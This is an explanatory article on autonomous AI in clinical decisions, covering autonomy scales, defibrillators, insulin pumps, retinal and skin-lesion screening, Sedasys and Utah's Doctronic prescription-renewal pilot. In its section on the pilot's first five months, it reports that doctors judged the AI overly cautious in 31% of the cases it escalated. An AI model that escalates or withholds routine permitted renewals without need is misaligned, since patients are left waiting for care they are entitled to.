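# Should AI Make Clinical Decisions Without a Clinician?

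## What is an end-to-end automated clinical decision?

A clinical decision is a choice about one patient's care, such as whether a lump needs a biopsy, which antibiotic to give, or whether a man with chest pain can go home. Clinicians (doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other licensed professionals) normally make that choice, often using a machine's measurement. A decision is automated end to end when a system gathers the information, decides and triggers the action, and no clinician reviews the case before the action takes effect. The system can be a simple device that follows a fixed rule or a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on text and can interview patients, reason about cases and write recommendations.

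Whether medicine should allow this became a sharp dispute in 2026. In August, the physician Ezekiel Emanuel and the investor Vinod Khosla argued in the JAMA article *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* that AI alone is likely to do the thinking parts of medicine better than physicians, even physicians who use AI. But the American Medical Association (AMA) had adopted a policy in June that AI should assist and not decide, and the American College of Physicians (ACP) wants AI limited to a supportive role.

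Part of the trouble is that two people can both favour "a human in the loop" when one means a clinician who does nearly everything and the other means a clinician who does nearly nothing.

### The steps of a decision

Emanuel and Khosla name five cognitive tasks at which, in their view, generative AI already rivals or outperforms licensed physicians: getting the relevant information from the patient, listing the possible diagnoses, specifying tests, prescribing treatment in line with guidelines, and managing chronic disease. Their list omits carrying out the decision. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) include this step in an older engineering scheme, which has four kinds of function that a designer can automate: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the action out. The designer can choose a different degree of automation for each, so a machine might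 do all the analysis but carry out none of the actions.

Together the two lists give six steps. Take a 58-year-old woman who is on one drug for high blood pressure, and suppose that software handles everything:

1. Gather information. A cuff at home sends her readings to a server every morning, and the software asks her by text message whether she has felt dizzy or skipped any pills.
2. Diagnose. The software averages two weeks of readings, gets 152/94, and concludes that the drug is not controlling her pressure.
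3. Choose tests. A rule calls for a blood test of her kidney function and potassium before any change of dose, and the software orders it.
4. Choose treatment. The software picks between a higher dose of the same drug and a second drug.
5. Act. The new prescription goes to the pharmacy, or a message tells her to take two tablets instead of one.
6. Follow up. The next month's readings show whether the change worked, and the software either starts again from the top or calls in a clinician.

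A clinic can automate any of these steps and keep the rest. It might buy only the cuff, or let software run the first four steps and have a nurse press the button at the fifth. It might also automate only the fifth, so that a doctor chooses the drug and software sends the prescription electronically to the pharmacy.

A human check between choosing and acting can stop a mistake before it affects the patient, but only if the mistake would lead to an action. If the software wrongly concludes at step 2 that her pressure is fine, it sends nothing to a clinician for approval, and she stays on the wrong dose. A tool that forwards only the worrying cases has in effect decided alone about everyone else.

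### Levels of autonomy

An assistive AI informs a clinician, who makes the decision. With a clinician in the loop, the system may propose decisions, but a clinician must approve each one before it takes effect. A 2025 World Medical Association (WMA) statement defines a strict form of this, in which a licensed physician must review every AI output and keep final authority over it before it affects care. The WMA also accepts that AI may perform some well-defined tasks independently under human accountability, which is hard to reconcile with a physician reviewing every output. With a clinician on the loop, the system acts on its own while a clinician monitors it, reviews a sample of cases afterwards, or can step in. Under full autonomy, no clinician oversees the system.

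The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), an American organization that evaluates digital health products, published a scale for prescribing in early 2026 after a workshop with health systems, insurers, developers and federal agencies. The scale's examples all concern blood pressure. FDA in the bottom row stands for the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices.

| PHTI level | What happens | Clinician's position | Use and evidence, early 2026 |
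|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | The clinician gives standard care without AI-enabled decision support | Decides | None listed |
| 1. Assistive AI | A device displays blood pressure trends; the clinician reviews them and decides whether to adjust the drug | Decides | Most existing tools sit at Level 1 or 2; randomized trials found better adherence to guidelines and modest falls in blood pressure |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | AI analyses the readings and recommends an adjustment, or escalates out-of-range values; the clinician must approve | In the loop | As for Level 1 |
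| 3. Supervised autonomy | AI tells the patient to change the dose, using an approved algorithm; clinicians intervene only if the patient crosses a safety threshold | On the loop | Limited in practice; pilots of autonomous coaching lowered blood pressure |
| 4. Full autonomy | AI independently starts and adjusts prescriptions | None | Hypothetical; no FDA-cleared product operates without oversight |

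Levels 3 and 4 both count as end-to-end automation because in both, the patient can take a different dose before any clinician reviews her case. PHTI notes that Utah had approved a pilot in which an AI system renews routine prescriptions with no human involved. That pilot, which was outside the FDA's process, is close to Level 4, though renewing a prescription is a smaller step than starting one.

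PHTI's claim that evidence is building for the upper levels deserves some skepticism. The randomized trials it cites tested Levels 1 and 2, where a clinician stood between the software and the patient, so they cannot show how the software would have done without one. The coaching trial it cites for Level 3 had no comparison group and tested lifestyle advice, not drug doses.

The AMA classifies software differently in *CPT Appendix S*, which guides the wording of the billing codes that American doctors use. The panel in charge of those codes revised the appendix in May 2026. "Assistive" software supplies relevant data without interpreting it. "Augmentative" software derives a new measure, such as a risk score. "Autonomous" software interprets the data and reaches a conclusion without a physician's involvement at the time. The previous version of the appendix, *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy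 for Medical Services and Procedures* (2025), gives retinal imaging as the example of autonomous software.

In the AMA's scheme, "autonomous" describes how the software reaches its conclusion, not what happens next. At Level I, a physician must still accept or reject the recommendation, as in any ordinary clinician-in-the-loop system. At Level II, the physician gets a reasonable opportunity to cancel the action before it happens, for instance through an alert. At Level III, the action goes ahead unless a physician intervenes, and the AMA still expects a physician to review how the software performs over many such actions. No AMA level matches PHTI's Level 4. Richard Frank, who co-chaired the group that drafted the AMA scheme, told the AMA that autonomous devices would remain under the judgment of the physician.

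Even "semi-autonomous" has two nearly opposite meanings. PHTI uses it to mean that a clinician must approve. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026), a paper on diagnostic AI in sub-Saharan Africa, uses it for systems whose outputs staff may act on without mandatory review, typically because of workflow pressure or poor infrastructure. The paper calls a system an autonomous diagnostic agent if it analyses a patient's own data without real-time input from a clinician, its makers intend someone to act on the output, and no human has to review the output before someone acts on it. The review condition matters most, because a product sold as decision support can meet it in a clinic that has nobody to read the output.

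### Sensitivity, specificity and the standard of care

Claims that a machine matches or beats doctors at diagnosis often rest on its sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears.

Suppose software reads chest X-rays from 1,000 people, 20 of whom have tuberculosis, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity (the figures are invented). The software flags 18 of the 20 people with tuberculosis and misses 2. It clears 882 of the 980 people without the disease and wrongly flags 98. Of the 116 people it flags, only 18, fewer than one in six, have tuberculosis. A test can have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity and still be wrong about most of the people it flags, because the disease is rare.

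The developer can change the threshold score at which the software raises a flag. A lower threshold finds more patients but causes more false alarms. It might find 19 of the 20 patients, for example, while increasing false alarms from 98 to 196. Statistics alone can't determine whether finding one more patient justifies calling back 98 more healthy people. A missed patient goes untreated and may infect others, as Brown and Yamoah point out, while a healthy person who is called back loses a day and has another test. A clinician making the decision can lower the threshold for a man who is coughing blood, but with end-to-end automation, someone has set the threshold and any exceptions in advance.

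These numbers also need a point of comparison. In law and in ordinary medical usage, the standard of care is what a reasonably competent clinician would do in the same circumstances. Participants in the PHTI workshop instead wanted to use the care that patients get now, which falls far short of that standard. PHTI cites a 2003 study that found only about half of patients received the care that guidelines recommend. Only one in four American adults with high blood pressure has it under control.

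Whether an automated system looks better or worse can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose that, among 100 people with high blood pressure, present care controls it in 25, an automated system would control it in 50, and a competent clinician with enough time would control it in 70. The system would help 25 more people than present care but 20 fewer than the clinician. PHTI compares the system with present care, which is more realistic for a patient who has no such clinician to go to. But this standard also lets worse software pass in places where existing care is worse. The workshop's participants accepted something like this, observing that poorly resourced health systems may settle for weaker evidence when the alternative is plainly worse.

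### Accuracy, safety and legitimacy

People in this debate tend to conflate three questions: whether AI is more accurate than a clinician, whether it is safe to leave unchecked, and whether it is legitimate for AI to decide at all.

Accuracy is how often the output is right, compared with a clinician's on the same cases. High accuracy, even on real patients, does not establish that using the system would benefit them. In the view of the physician Adam Rodman, quoted in Narang (2026), a study that tested LLMs on emergency-room cases validates the models' diagnostic performance but does not mean that deploying them would by itself make a difference to patients.

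Safety depends on which mistakes remain and on whether anything catches them. Suppose that clinicians who adjust blood pressure drugs make 30 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, all of them harmless delays in raising a dose. Software makes 10, but in two of them it prescribes a drug that raises potassium to patients whose kidneys cannot clear it, and their hearts may stop. The software is more dangerous even though it makes a third as many mistakes. A clinician who saw the kidney results might have caught both errors. Emanuel and Khosla doubt that such checks help on balance, which is an empirical claim that needs testing. Conversely, software no more accurate than a doctor could be safe on its own if it reliably practised escalation, meaning that it passed doubtful cases to a human instead of deciding them.

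Legitimacy concerns who may decide about a patient, regardless of how well they perform. A surgeon who operates without consent has wronged the patient even when the operation succeeds. Brown and Yamoah describe AI screening for diabetic eye disease and tuberculosis in Zambia, where validation studies reported good diagnostic performance. Patients had no formal way to learn that software was making the determination, or to have a human verify it before anyone acted. The AMA relies heavily on legitimacy in *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), where it assigns judgment and accountability to physicians however the technology develops.

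A question from John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* illustrates the confusion: would you really want an LLM to treat you in the emergency room for chest pain? Someone might say no because the LLM could miss a heart attack, because nobody would notice if it did, or because a person should be accountable for the decision. A good trial could remove the worry about missed heart attacks without addressing the worry about accountability. And even if patients have a strong claim to an accountable human, that does not show that the human improves the diagnosis.

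### Why "life-critical" does not mean "complex"

A decision is life-critical when an error can plausibly cause death or irreversible harm. Many life-critical decisions are simple. When a chaotic electrical rhythm stops the heart from pumping, a shock may restore the beat, and delay kills within minutes. But the only options are to shock or not, and the choice depends on one kind of data, the heart's electrical trace. It is much harder to choose a treatment for a stubborn rash in a patient who has three other illnesses and firm views about side effects, though a mistake there is seldom fatal.

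The FDA also treats stakes as a separate matter in its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the agency is considering a grid with two axes. One is what the software does, from supplying information to acting by itself, and the other is how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be. Neither axis measures complexity. The grid is only a proposal for comment, and Covington notes that the FDA has not specified how much scrutiny it would apply to each part of the grid.

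Complexity also matters because it makes a system harder to test. Engineers can test a device with one input and two outputs in most of the situations it will be used in, but an LLM that interviews patients will eventually encounter a combination of facts that no tester thought of.

The same task can also carry different stakes for different patients. Doubling a dose is routine for the 58-year-old woman if her kidneys are healthy. Following the same text message could kill an 80-year-old man with failing kidneys and a history of falls. A system that handles only "low-risk" prescribing therefore has to recognise patients for whom a routine change is risky.

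## Where do machines already decide without a clinician?

### Defibrillators

For decades, automated external defibrillators (AEDs) have decided without a clinician whether to shock a person whose heart has stopped pumping blood. An AED is the portable box on the wall of an airport or gym. A bystander sticks two pads to the person's chest, and the AED reads the heart's electrical trace through them for a few seconds. An algorithm then classifies the rhythm as one that a shock may correct, mainly ventricular fibrillation (a chaotic quivering of the heart's main chambers), or one that a shock won't help, such as a flat line. If the rhythm is shockable, the AED charges and either delivers the shock or tells the bystander to press a button. The button lets the bystander make sure nobody is touching the patient when the shock is delivered. It doesn't serve as a check on the diagnosis, since most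 bystanders couldn't read the trace.

The AED's algorithm makes few mistakes. *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system* (Didon, Jekova and colleagues, 2024) compared one model's decisions in 285 cardiac arrests in and around Paris with the judgement of three emergency physicians who later studied the same traces. The AED recommended a shock in 657 of the 692 analyses where the physicians saw ventricular fibrillation, a sensitivity of 94.9%. It recommended a needless shock in only 10 of 1,720 analyses of other rhythms. All 35 misses involved a newer feature that starts analysing during chest compressions, which distort the trace. In the standard analysis, with compressions paused, the AED caught all 283 cases. Some of the researchers work for the manufacturer. The study also included only patients for whom the AED had recommended a shock at the first analysis, so the results exclude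 anyone the AED missed at that point.

The American Heart Association's performance goals for AEDs are stricter on specificity for a normal rhythm (more than 99%) than on sensitivity for ventricular fibrillation (more than 90%). An AED that misses a shockable rhythm will analyse again within about two minutes, whereas a shock can put a working heart into a fatal rhythm. Needless shocks do happen. *Atrial fibrillation mimicking ventricular fibrillation confuses an automated external defibrillator* (Hulleman, Blom and colleagues, 2018) describes a 47-year-old man in cardiac arrest whose AED mistook small waves from the heart's upper chambers for ventricular fibrillation.

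The best evidence that AEDs save lives is a 2004 trial that randomly assigned community sites to have volunteers trained in cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) alone or in both CPR and AED use. According to the review *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, 30 of 128 people at the AED sites survived to leave hospital, compared with 15 of 107 at the CPR-only sites. The *Indian Society of Electrocardiology Position Statement on Improving CPR Awareness* reports that the volunteers delivered no inappropriate shocks. Only two of the survivors were in residential complexes, though most cardiac arrests happen at home.

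Later observational data also link public AEDs to better outcomes. *National AED registries and coordinated AED systems* reports that in Japan, 38.5% of patients who got a shock from a public AED were alive a month later with good brain function, compared with 18.2% of those who did not. Some of that gap is probably due to where people collapsed and how fast somebody reached them. *The use of drone-delivered Automated External Defibrillators in the emergency response* reports that bystanders still use an AED in only about 5% to 10% of cardiac arrests outside hospital, largely because they can't find one in time.

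An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) does the same job inside the body of someone at high risk, without anyone pressing a button. A cardiologist programs it in advance with a heart rate and a duration, and it treats rhythms that exceed them. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* explains that the decision rests mainly on the rate of the ventricles, so a heart that is racing for some other reason can set the device off. Electrical noise from a broken wire can also set it off.

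ICDs reduce the risk of sudden cardiac death (Koya, Temma and colleagues, 2025, *Impact of Statement-Concordant Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Programming on Therapy Reduction*), but they make more mistakes than AEDs, and the patient is usually awake to feel them. *Incidence and risk factors for first and recurrent ICD shock therapy* followed a recent group of patients for a median of more than four years and found that one in eight received an appropriate shock. Inappropriate shocks were about one-fifth as common. They are more common with a newer type of ICD, whose wire sits outside the heart and veins. In its pivotal study, 9.8% of patients had an inappropriate shock within a year. The manufacturer then added an algorithm to filter out signals from the upper chambers, and *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year* reports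 a rate of 7.1% in ordinary use. Better patient selection and surgical technique may explain part of the fall.

Cardiologists have also cut the error rate by changing the rule. *Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillators in Children* reports that over 14 years, 22% of young patients had inappropriate shocks, some of them caused by exercise. The error rate dropped quickly once doctors raised the heart-rate threshold, eventually to 230–250 beats a minute, and made the device wait longer before acting. The ICDs still detected the dangerous rhythms. An ICD records each shock so that a cardiologist can check afterwards whether it was right, and these checks are a large part of why the programming improved.

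### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin and have to supply it themselves. Too little insulin lets blood glucose rise, which damages the eyes and kidneys over the years. Too much causes hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose), which can lead to seizures, coma and death.

An automated insulin delivery system consists of a glucose sensor under the skin, a pump, and an algorithm that connects them. In Control-IQ, a widely studied version, the algorithm predicts glucose levels and adjusts the flow of insulin every five minutes. It also gives extra doses when glucose is too high. Most of these systems are "hybrid": the user still has to enter meals, because food raises glucose faster than injected insulin can lower it. A clinician chooses the initial settings and reviews the data at appointments, but could not practically approve each of the 288 adjustments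 a day.

The main safeguard against hypoglycaemia is the algorithm reducing or stopping insulin when it forecasts low blood sugar. The sensor also sounds an alarm so the wearer can eat some sugar. Stopping the pump cannot remove insulin already in the body, so the forecast has to be early as well as accurate.

Trials have tested whether automated insulin delivery reduces both high and low glucose. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* randomized people aged 2 to 80 at 32 centres to an automated system or to injections for six months. Among those who started with poor control, HbA1c (a measure of average glucose over the past few months) fell by 0.7 percentage points more in the automated group than in the injection group. Among those who started with better control, the automated group spent 4.8 percentage points less time below 70 mg/dL, the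 usual threshold for hypoglycaemia, or over an hour less per day. The second result matters because any system can lower average glucose by giving more insulin and causing more lows.

Some people in the injection group had no continuous sensor, so part of the benefit may have come from the sensor and not the automation. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* summarizes a trial that better isolates the effect of automation because both groups wore sensors. In that trial, 102 children aged 2 to 5 used either Control-IQ or standard care for 13 weeks. The children on Control-IQ spent 12.4 percentage points more time in the target range, about three extra hours a day. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pooled seven trials in adults and children and found the largest gain overnight, about 18 percentage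 points, when the wearer is asleep and least able to step in.

The newest evidence concerns type 2 diabetes, in which the body responds poorly to insulin. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten randomized trials with 786 adults and found a gain in time in range of 22 percentage points, or more than five hours a day. Some of these patients can use a fully closed loop, which does not require them to enter meals. A trial described in *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* tested a fully closed loop in 26 people on dialysis. They spent 52.8% of their time in range with the closed loop and 37.7% with conventional treatment, and very little time with low glucose under either. One patient had a severe hypoglycaemic episode during the closed-loop period, while the algorithm was not running.

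All of these trials measured glucose over weeks or months. They were too short and too small to show whether automation prevents blindness or death, although better glucose control is a good reason to expect fewer complications.

### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye, and treatment works best before the patient notices symptoms. In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, to detect it in primary care. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty. A staff member with some training photographs the patient's eyes, and a deep-learning model (software trained on labelled images) reports within minutes whether there is more than mild disease. Patients who test positive go to an eye specialist, and the others return for screening in a year.

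The trial behind the authorization, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at primary care clinics. The researchers compared the software with a much stricter reference than a family doctor or an ordinary eye examination. Certified photographers took wide-field stereoscopic photographs and cross-sectional scans of each retina, and a specialist reading centre graded them. By that standard, 198 participants had more than mild disease.

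The software's sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%. It missed about 25 of the 198 people with the disease, and roughly three in four of the people it flagged had it. Both figures beat the targets the researchers set in advance, 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, although the confidence interval for sensitivity extends below the target, to 81.8%. The software could read the photographs of 96.1% of participants.

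Measured accuracy also depends on the grading standard. In a Dutch study that the review *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* cites, IDx-DR's sensitivity ranged from 79% to 91% and its specificity from 85% to 94% across standards.

According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer reports that over 1,000 clinics have deployed the system, and by contract the manufacturer accepts liability in place of the clinician. Competitors have followed, including EyeArt in 2020. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) covers three pivotal studies of another competitor, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients, though some of its authors work for the company that makes AEYE-DS. All of these products are autonomous only in a limited sense. The software decides who sees a specialist, but the specialist makes the final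 diagnosis and chooses the treatment.

### Software that clears X-rays and skin lesions

The next two systems exist mainly to clear people. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports on chest X-rays without a radiologist reading them if it finds nothing abnormal, and sends the rest to a radiologist. In 2022 it received a CE mark, which medical devices need for sale in the European Union.

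The case for software that clears normal chest X-rays rests on how many of them are normal. Only 1% to 20% show disease, according to *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, so radiologists spend most of their time confirming that nothing is wrong, and the monotony may make them miss things. A developer can set the software to clear only the most obviously normal images and still save radiologists a lot of work. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 X-rays are abnormal, and the software clears 400, one of which is abnormal. Its sensitivity is 98%, and radiologists have 40% fewer X-rays to read. But one patient wrongly gets a normal report, and the hospital won't find such errors unless someone rereads a sample of the cleared images.

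AI also makes decisions about suspected skin cancer, where a mistake can do more harm. In Britain's National Health Service (NHS), a family doctor who sees a suspicious mole can refer the patient to an urgent pathway, but only about 6% of these referrals turn out to be cancer. DERM, made by Skin Analytics, analyzes a magnified photograph of the lesion that a staff member takes with a smartphone. It assigns the lesion to one of seven categories, from benign to melanoma, and chooses the most dangerous if the lesion has features of several. If DERM labels the lesion benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway with advice on what changes to watch for. An NHS dermatologist reviews the case if DERM labels the lesion cancerous or precancerous.

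The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, examined the evidence in NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). The main accuracy figures for DERM working alone were these:

| Source of data | DERM's sensitivity for cancer | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Company data from NHS sites, 2020–2023 | 97% (95% for melanoma) | None |
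| DERM-005 study | 94.0% | 97.0% for dermatologists reading images remotely |
| DERM-003 study | 96.0% | 93.8% for dermatologists in person |

Neither study formally tested for equivalence, and the differences could be due to chance. In DERM-003, DERM was much worse than in-person dermatologists at recognizing harmless lesions, with a specificity of 45.0% compared with their 77.4%. In DERM-005, its specificity was about the same as that of the remote dermatologists.

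A hospital can ask a dermatologist to give a "second read" before DERM discharges anyone. NICE's assessors estimated that this would raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. But at two NHS hospital trusts, second readers overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges DERM proposed. About 60 of every 1,000 people urgently referred have cancer, so DERM alone would miss three of them, and adding a second read would cut that to about one. If DERM discharged 300 of the 1,000, in line with NHS England's estimate of around 30%, second readers would put 120 to 150 people back in the queue to catch about two cancers. This is a rough estimate because the rates come from different sites. The second read might be well worth it if the two cancers were melanomas, but a bad choice if they were slow-growing and the longer queue delayed someone else's diagnosis.

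*Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent hospital data, covering the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at one trust in north-west England. A dermatologist reviewed every proposed discharge. Of the 311 lesions with both a DERM diagnosis and a second read, four that DERM had called benign were cancer. Three were basal cell carcinomas, which rarely spread, and one was a squamous cell carcinoma, which can spread. The researchers concluded that it may be too early to remove the human review.

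They also found that DERM had a higher sensitivity (95.3%) than the dermatologists (88.5%). That comparison favors DERM because it covers only biopsied lesions, and a dermatologist had been suspicious enough to order the biopsy even when cancer was not the first diagnosis on the form. Neither figure counts cancers that both DERM and the dermatologists dismissed, because those lesions were not biopsied.

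DERM had labelled three more cancers, including an invasive melanoma, as probable actinic keratosis, a precancerous patch of skin. Those patients still saw a dermatologist because this trust sends patients with that label to clinic. A trust that treated the label as low priority could have left the melanoma to grow. The safety of DERM's output therefore depends partly on rules that each trust sets.

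An earlier follow-up, *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, was more reassuring because no patient whom DERM had discharged came back with cancer in the same lesion. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since the count would miss anyone who went to a different hospital or whose cancer had not yet grown enough to notice.

DERM can decide alone only for some patients. It does not assess lesions on the palms, soles or nails or under hair, and about a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway are ineligible. NICE also requires a clinician's review for people with black or brown skin, because DERM-003 included no black participants and only 1% of those in DERM-005 were black. Subject to these limits, NICE recommended DERM in May 2025 for three years while the NHS gathers more evidence, and it left the recommendation unchanged when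 it reviewed the guidance in March 2026. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises hospitals to get each patient's consent and to consider starting with second reads and moving to autonomous use once they are confident in the local set-up.

### Sedasys

A regulator's approval does not guarantee that anyone will use a machine. Sedasys, a machine from Johnson & Johnson's Ethicon division, gave the sedative propofol to people having a colonoscopy or a stomach examination. Propofol wears off quickly, but slightly too much can stop a patient's breathing, so in the United States an anaesthesia professional normally gives it. Sedasys was supposed to let the team doing the procedure sedate patients without one.

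A doctor or nurse entered a dose rate, and Sedasys worked out the opening dose from the patient's weight. It monitored oxygen, breathing, pulse and blood pressure, and buzzed a handset that the patient had to squeeze in reply. If oxygen fell to 92%, it paused the drug and restarted it at a lower rate. If the patient stopped breathing or oxygen fell too far, it stopped the drug until a clinician restarted it. The machine could reduce sedation by itself, but only a person could increase it. A clinician was in the room and on the loop throughout.

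The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2013) reports a 1,000-patient trial in which nurses sedated about half the patients with Sedasys and the rest with the usual combination of older drugs. Among colonoscopy patients, 5% of the Sedasys group had a spell of low oxygen, compared with 15% of the others. However, 12 of the 496 Sedasys patients became more deeply sedated than intended, compared with 5 of the other 504. No group received propofol from an anaesthesia professional, so the trial could not compare Sedasys with the person it was meant to replace.

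The FDA at first refused to approve Sedasys, an automated sedation system, because of the deep sedation. It approved the machine in 2013 on condition that patients were fairly healthy and an anaesthesia professional was immediately available. That condition undercut the reason for buying the machine. Anaesthesiologists also fought the machine, according to *J&J drops Sedasys automated sedation system* in Becker's ASC.

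Ethicon withdrew Sedasys in March 2016, less than a year into a limited launch, and denied that safety was the reason. Gapinski (2016), writing in the trade press, puts much of the blame on how American insurers pay. Sedasys cost $150 to $200 a case, compared with $600 to $2,000 for an anaesthesia professional. But the professional billed separately, and the clinic had to pay for Sedasys out of its fixed fee for the procedure, so a clinic that switched to Sedasys would lose money. One Seattle hospital had used Sedasys in more than 8,000 procedures and regretted its withdrawal.

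### What the accepted cases have in common

Each of the machines that clinicians have accepted measures one or two kinds of signal and has only a few possible actions, so thorough testing is feasible. Defibrillators act without a clinician because a patient in ventricular fibrillation cannot wait for a cardiologist, and insulin pumps do so because no clinician could adjust one every five minutes for life. Neither reason applies to a photograph of a mole, which a dermatologist could look at tomorrow. The argument for automating that decision is that there are too few dermatologists to check all the moles.

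Screening and treatment also differ in what happens after a mistake.

| System | Needless action | Missed case | When a miss comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| AED | A needless shock | Ventricular fibrillation continues | Often at the next analysis, within about two minutes |
| Insulin delivery | Low glucose | High glucose | Usually within the hour, on the sensor |
| IDx-DR | An unnecessary specialist visit | Eye disease goes untreated | At the next screening, normally a year later |
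| DERM | An unnecessary dermatologist review | Cancer grows | When the patient comes back, if at all |

A treatment device can injure the patient directly, but its errors tend to show quickly. A screening system's false alarms do little damage because a clinician sees everyone it flags. Its misses are the main danger, since the software sends those patients home without a clinician seeing them. These risks differ, so success at screening is weak evidence that a machine can safely prescribe or dose treatment, and vice versa.

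Blood pressure treatment looks like the next candidate. NYU Langone Health in New York already has software that adjusts patients' drugs from home readings, with a human in the loop. In MedCity News' *NYU Langone Health*, its informatics leaders say they expect to remove the human within about five years. They argue that the job follows clear guidelines and uses objective data, which is also true of insulin dosing. But an insulin system's sensor measures both the treatment's benefit and its main danger, low glucose. A blood pressure cuff shows whether the drug is working and whether the pressure has fallen too low, but it cannot detect a dangerous rise in potassium, which takes a blood test.

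## What happened when Utah let AI prescribe?

In January 2026, Utah announced that an AI system from the company Doctronic could renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) presented this as the first state-approved programme in the country to give AI a legal part in such decisions. Utah planned to withdraw physicians gradually, and seven months into the pilot they were still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, although news reports such as Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* described a system that worked without them. The results so far therefore come from AI with physician review.

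### What the agreement allows

Doctronic runs a website where people can discuss their health with a chatbot for free or pay $39 for a video visit with a doctor. Its software has no licence to authorize a prescription. Utah got around this with a regulatory sandbox, a time-limited agreement in which a regulator suspends some rules so that a company can test a product under supervision. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the state's licensing division and Doctronic signed the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* in October 2025.

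The licensing division promised that for 12 months it would not act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when the company's AI renews a prescription. It also promised not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, as long as the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. Other laws still apply, an injured patient can still sue, and the AI office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time.

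The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug or change a dose. The agreement lists 192 drugs, including contraceptives and treatments for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. It excludes controlled substances, which the law restricts because people may misuse them, and Doctronic also left out injectables. Some listed drugs are still dangerous. Apixaban and rivaroxaban prevent clots, but patients can bleed to death while taking them or have a stroke after stopping, so wrongly renewing or refusing a prescription can be life-threatening.

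A renewal works like this:

1. The patient proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the names match.
2. The system looks the patient up in Surescripts, an electronic network of prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor.
3. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether the patient has had side effects, new symptoms or new illnesses. It also asks about allergies, other medicines and any blood tests that the drug requires.
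4. The AI compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or escalates the case to a doctor.

The AI also escalates when the information conflicts or the patient may be having a complication from the drug. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists, who can see that a renewal came from an AI, can send it to a Doctronic doctor. But much of the safety check depends on what the patient knows, and patients can't report a problem they haven't noticed, such as worsening kidney function.

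Doctors' involvement shrinks in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the AI sends renewals by itself and a doctor reviews every one afterwards. This phase already counts as end-to-end automation. From then on, doctors review only 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The state has since tightened the rule for ending prior review. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own before prior review can end for that group, and the office must approve the change. Under the old rule, 250 renewals of allergy tablets and cholesterol drugs could have allowed renewals of blood thinners without prior review. If the groups match the nine classes on the drug list, the minimum for the whole list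 rises from 250 prescriptions to 2,250.

The agreement also listed things to measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but it didn't set a passing score. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy did set one for Legion Health, a company whose AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. Doctors must agree with Legion's AI on more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

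### The first five months

Utah published Doctronic's first five months of results in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. One or the other approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Doctors thought the AI had been overly cautious in 31% of the cases it escalated for clinical reasons.

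Out of 100 requests, the AI would recommend about 72 renewals. The first doctor would question six or seven of them, and about two would have neither doctor's support. Even the more generous rate, 97%, would not meet Legion's 98% standard.

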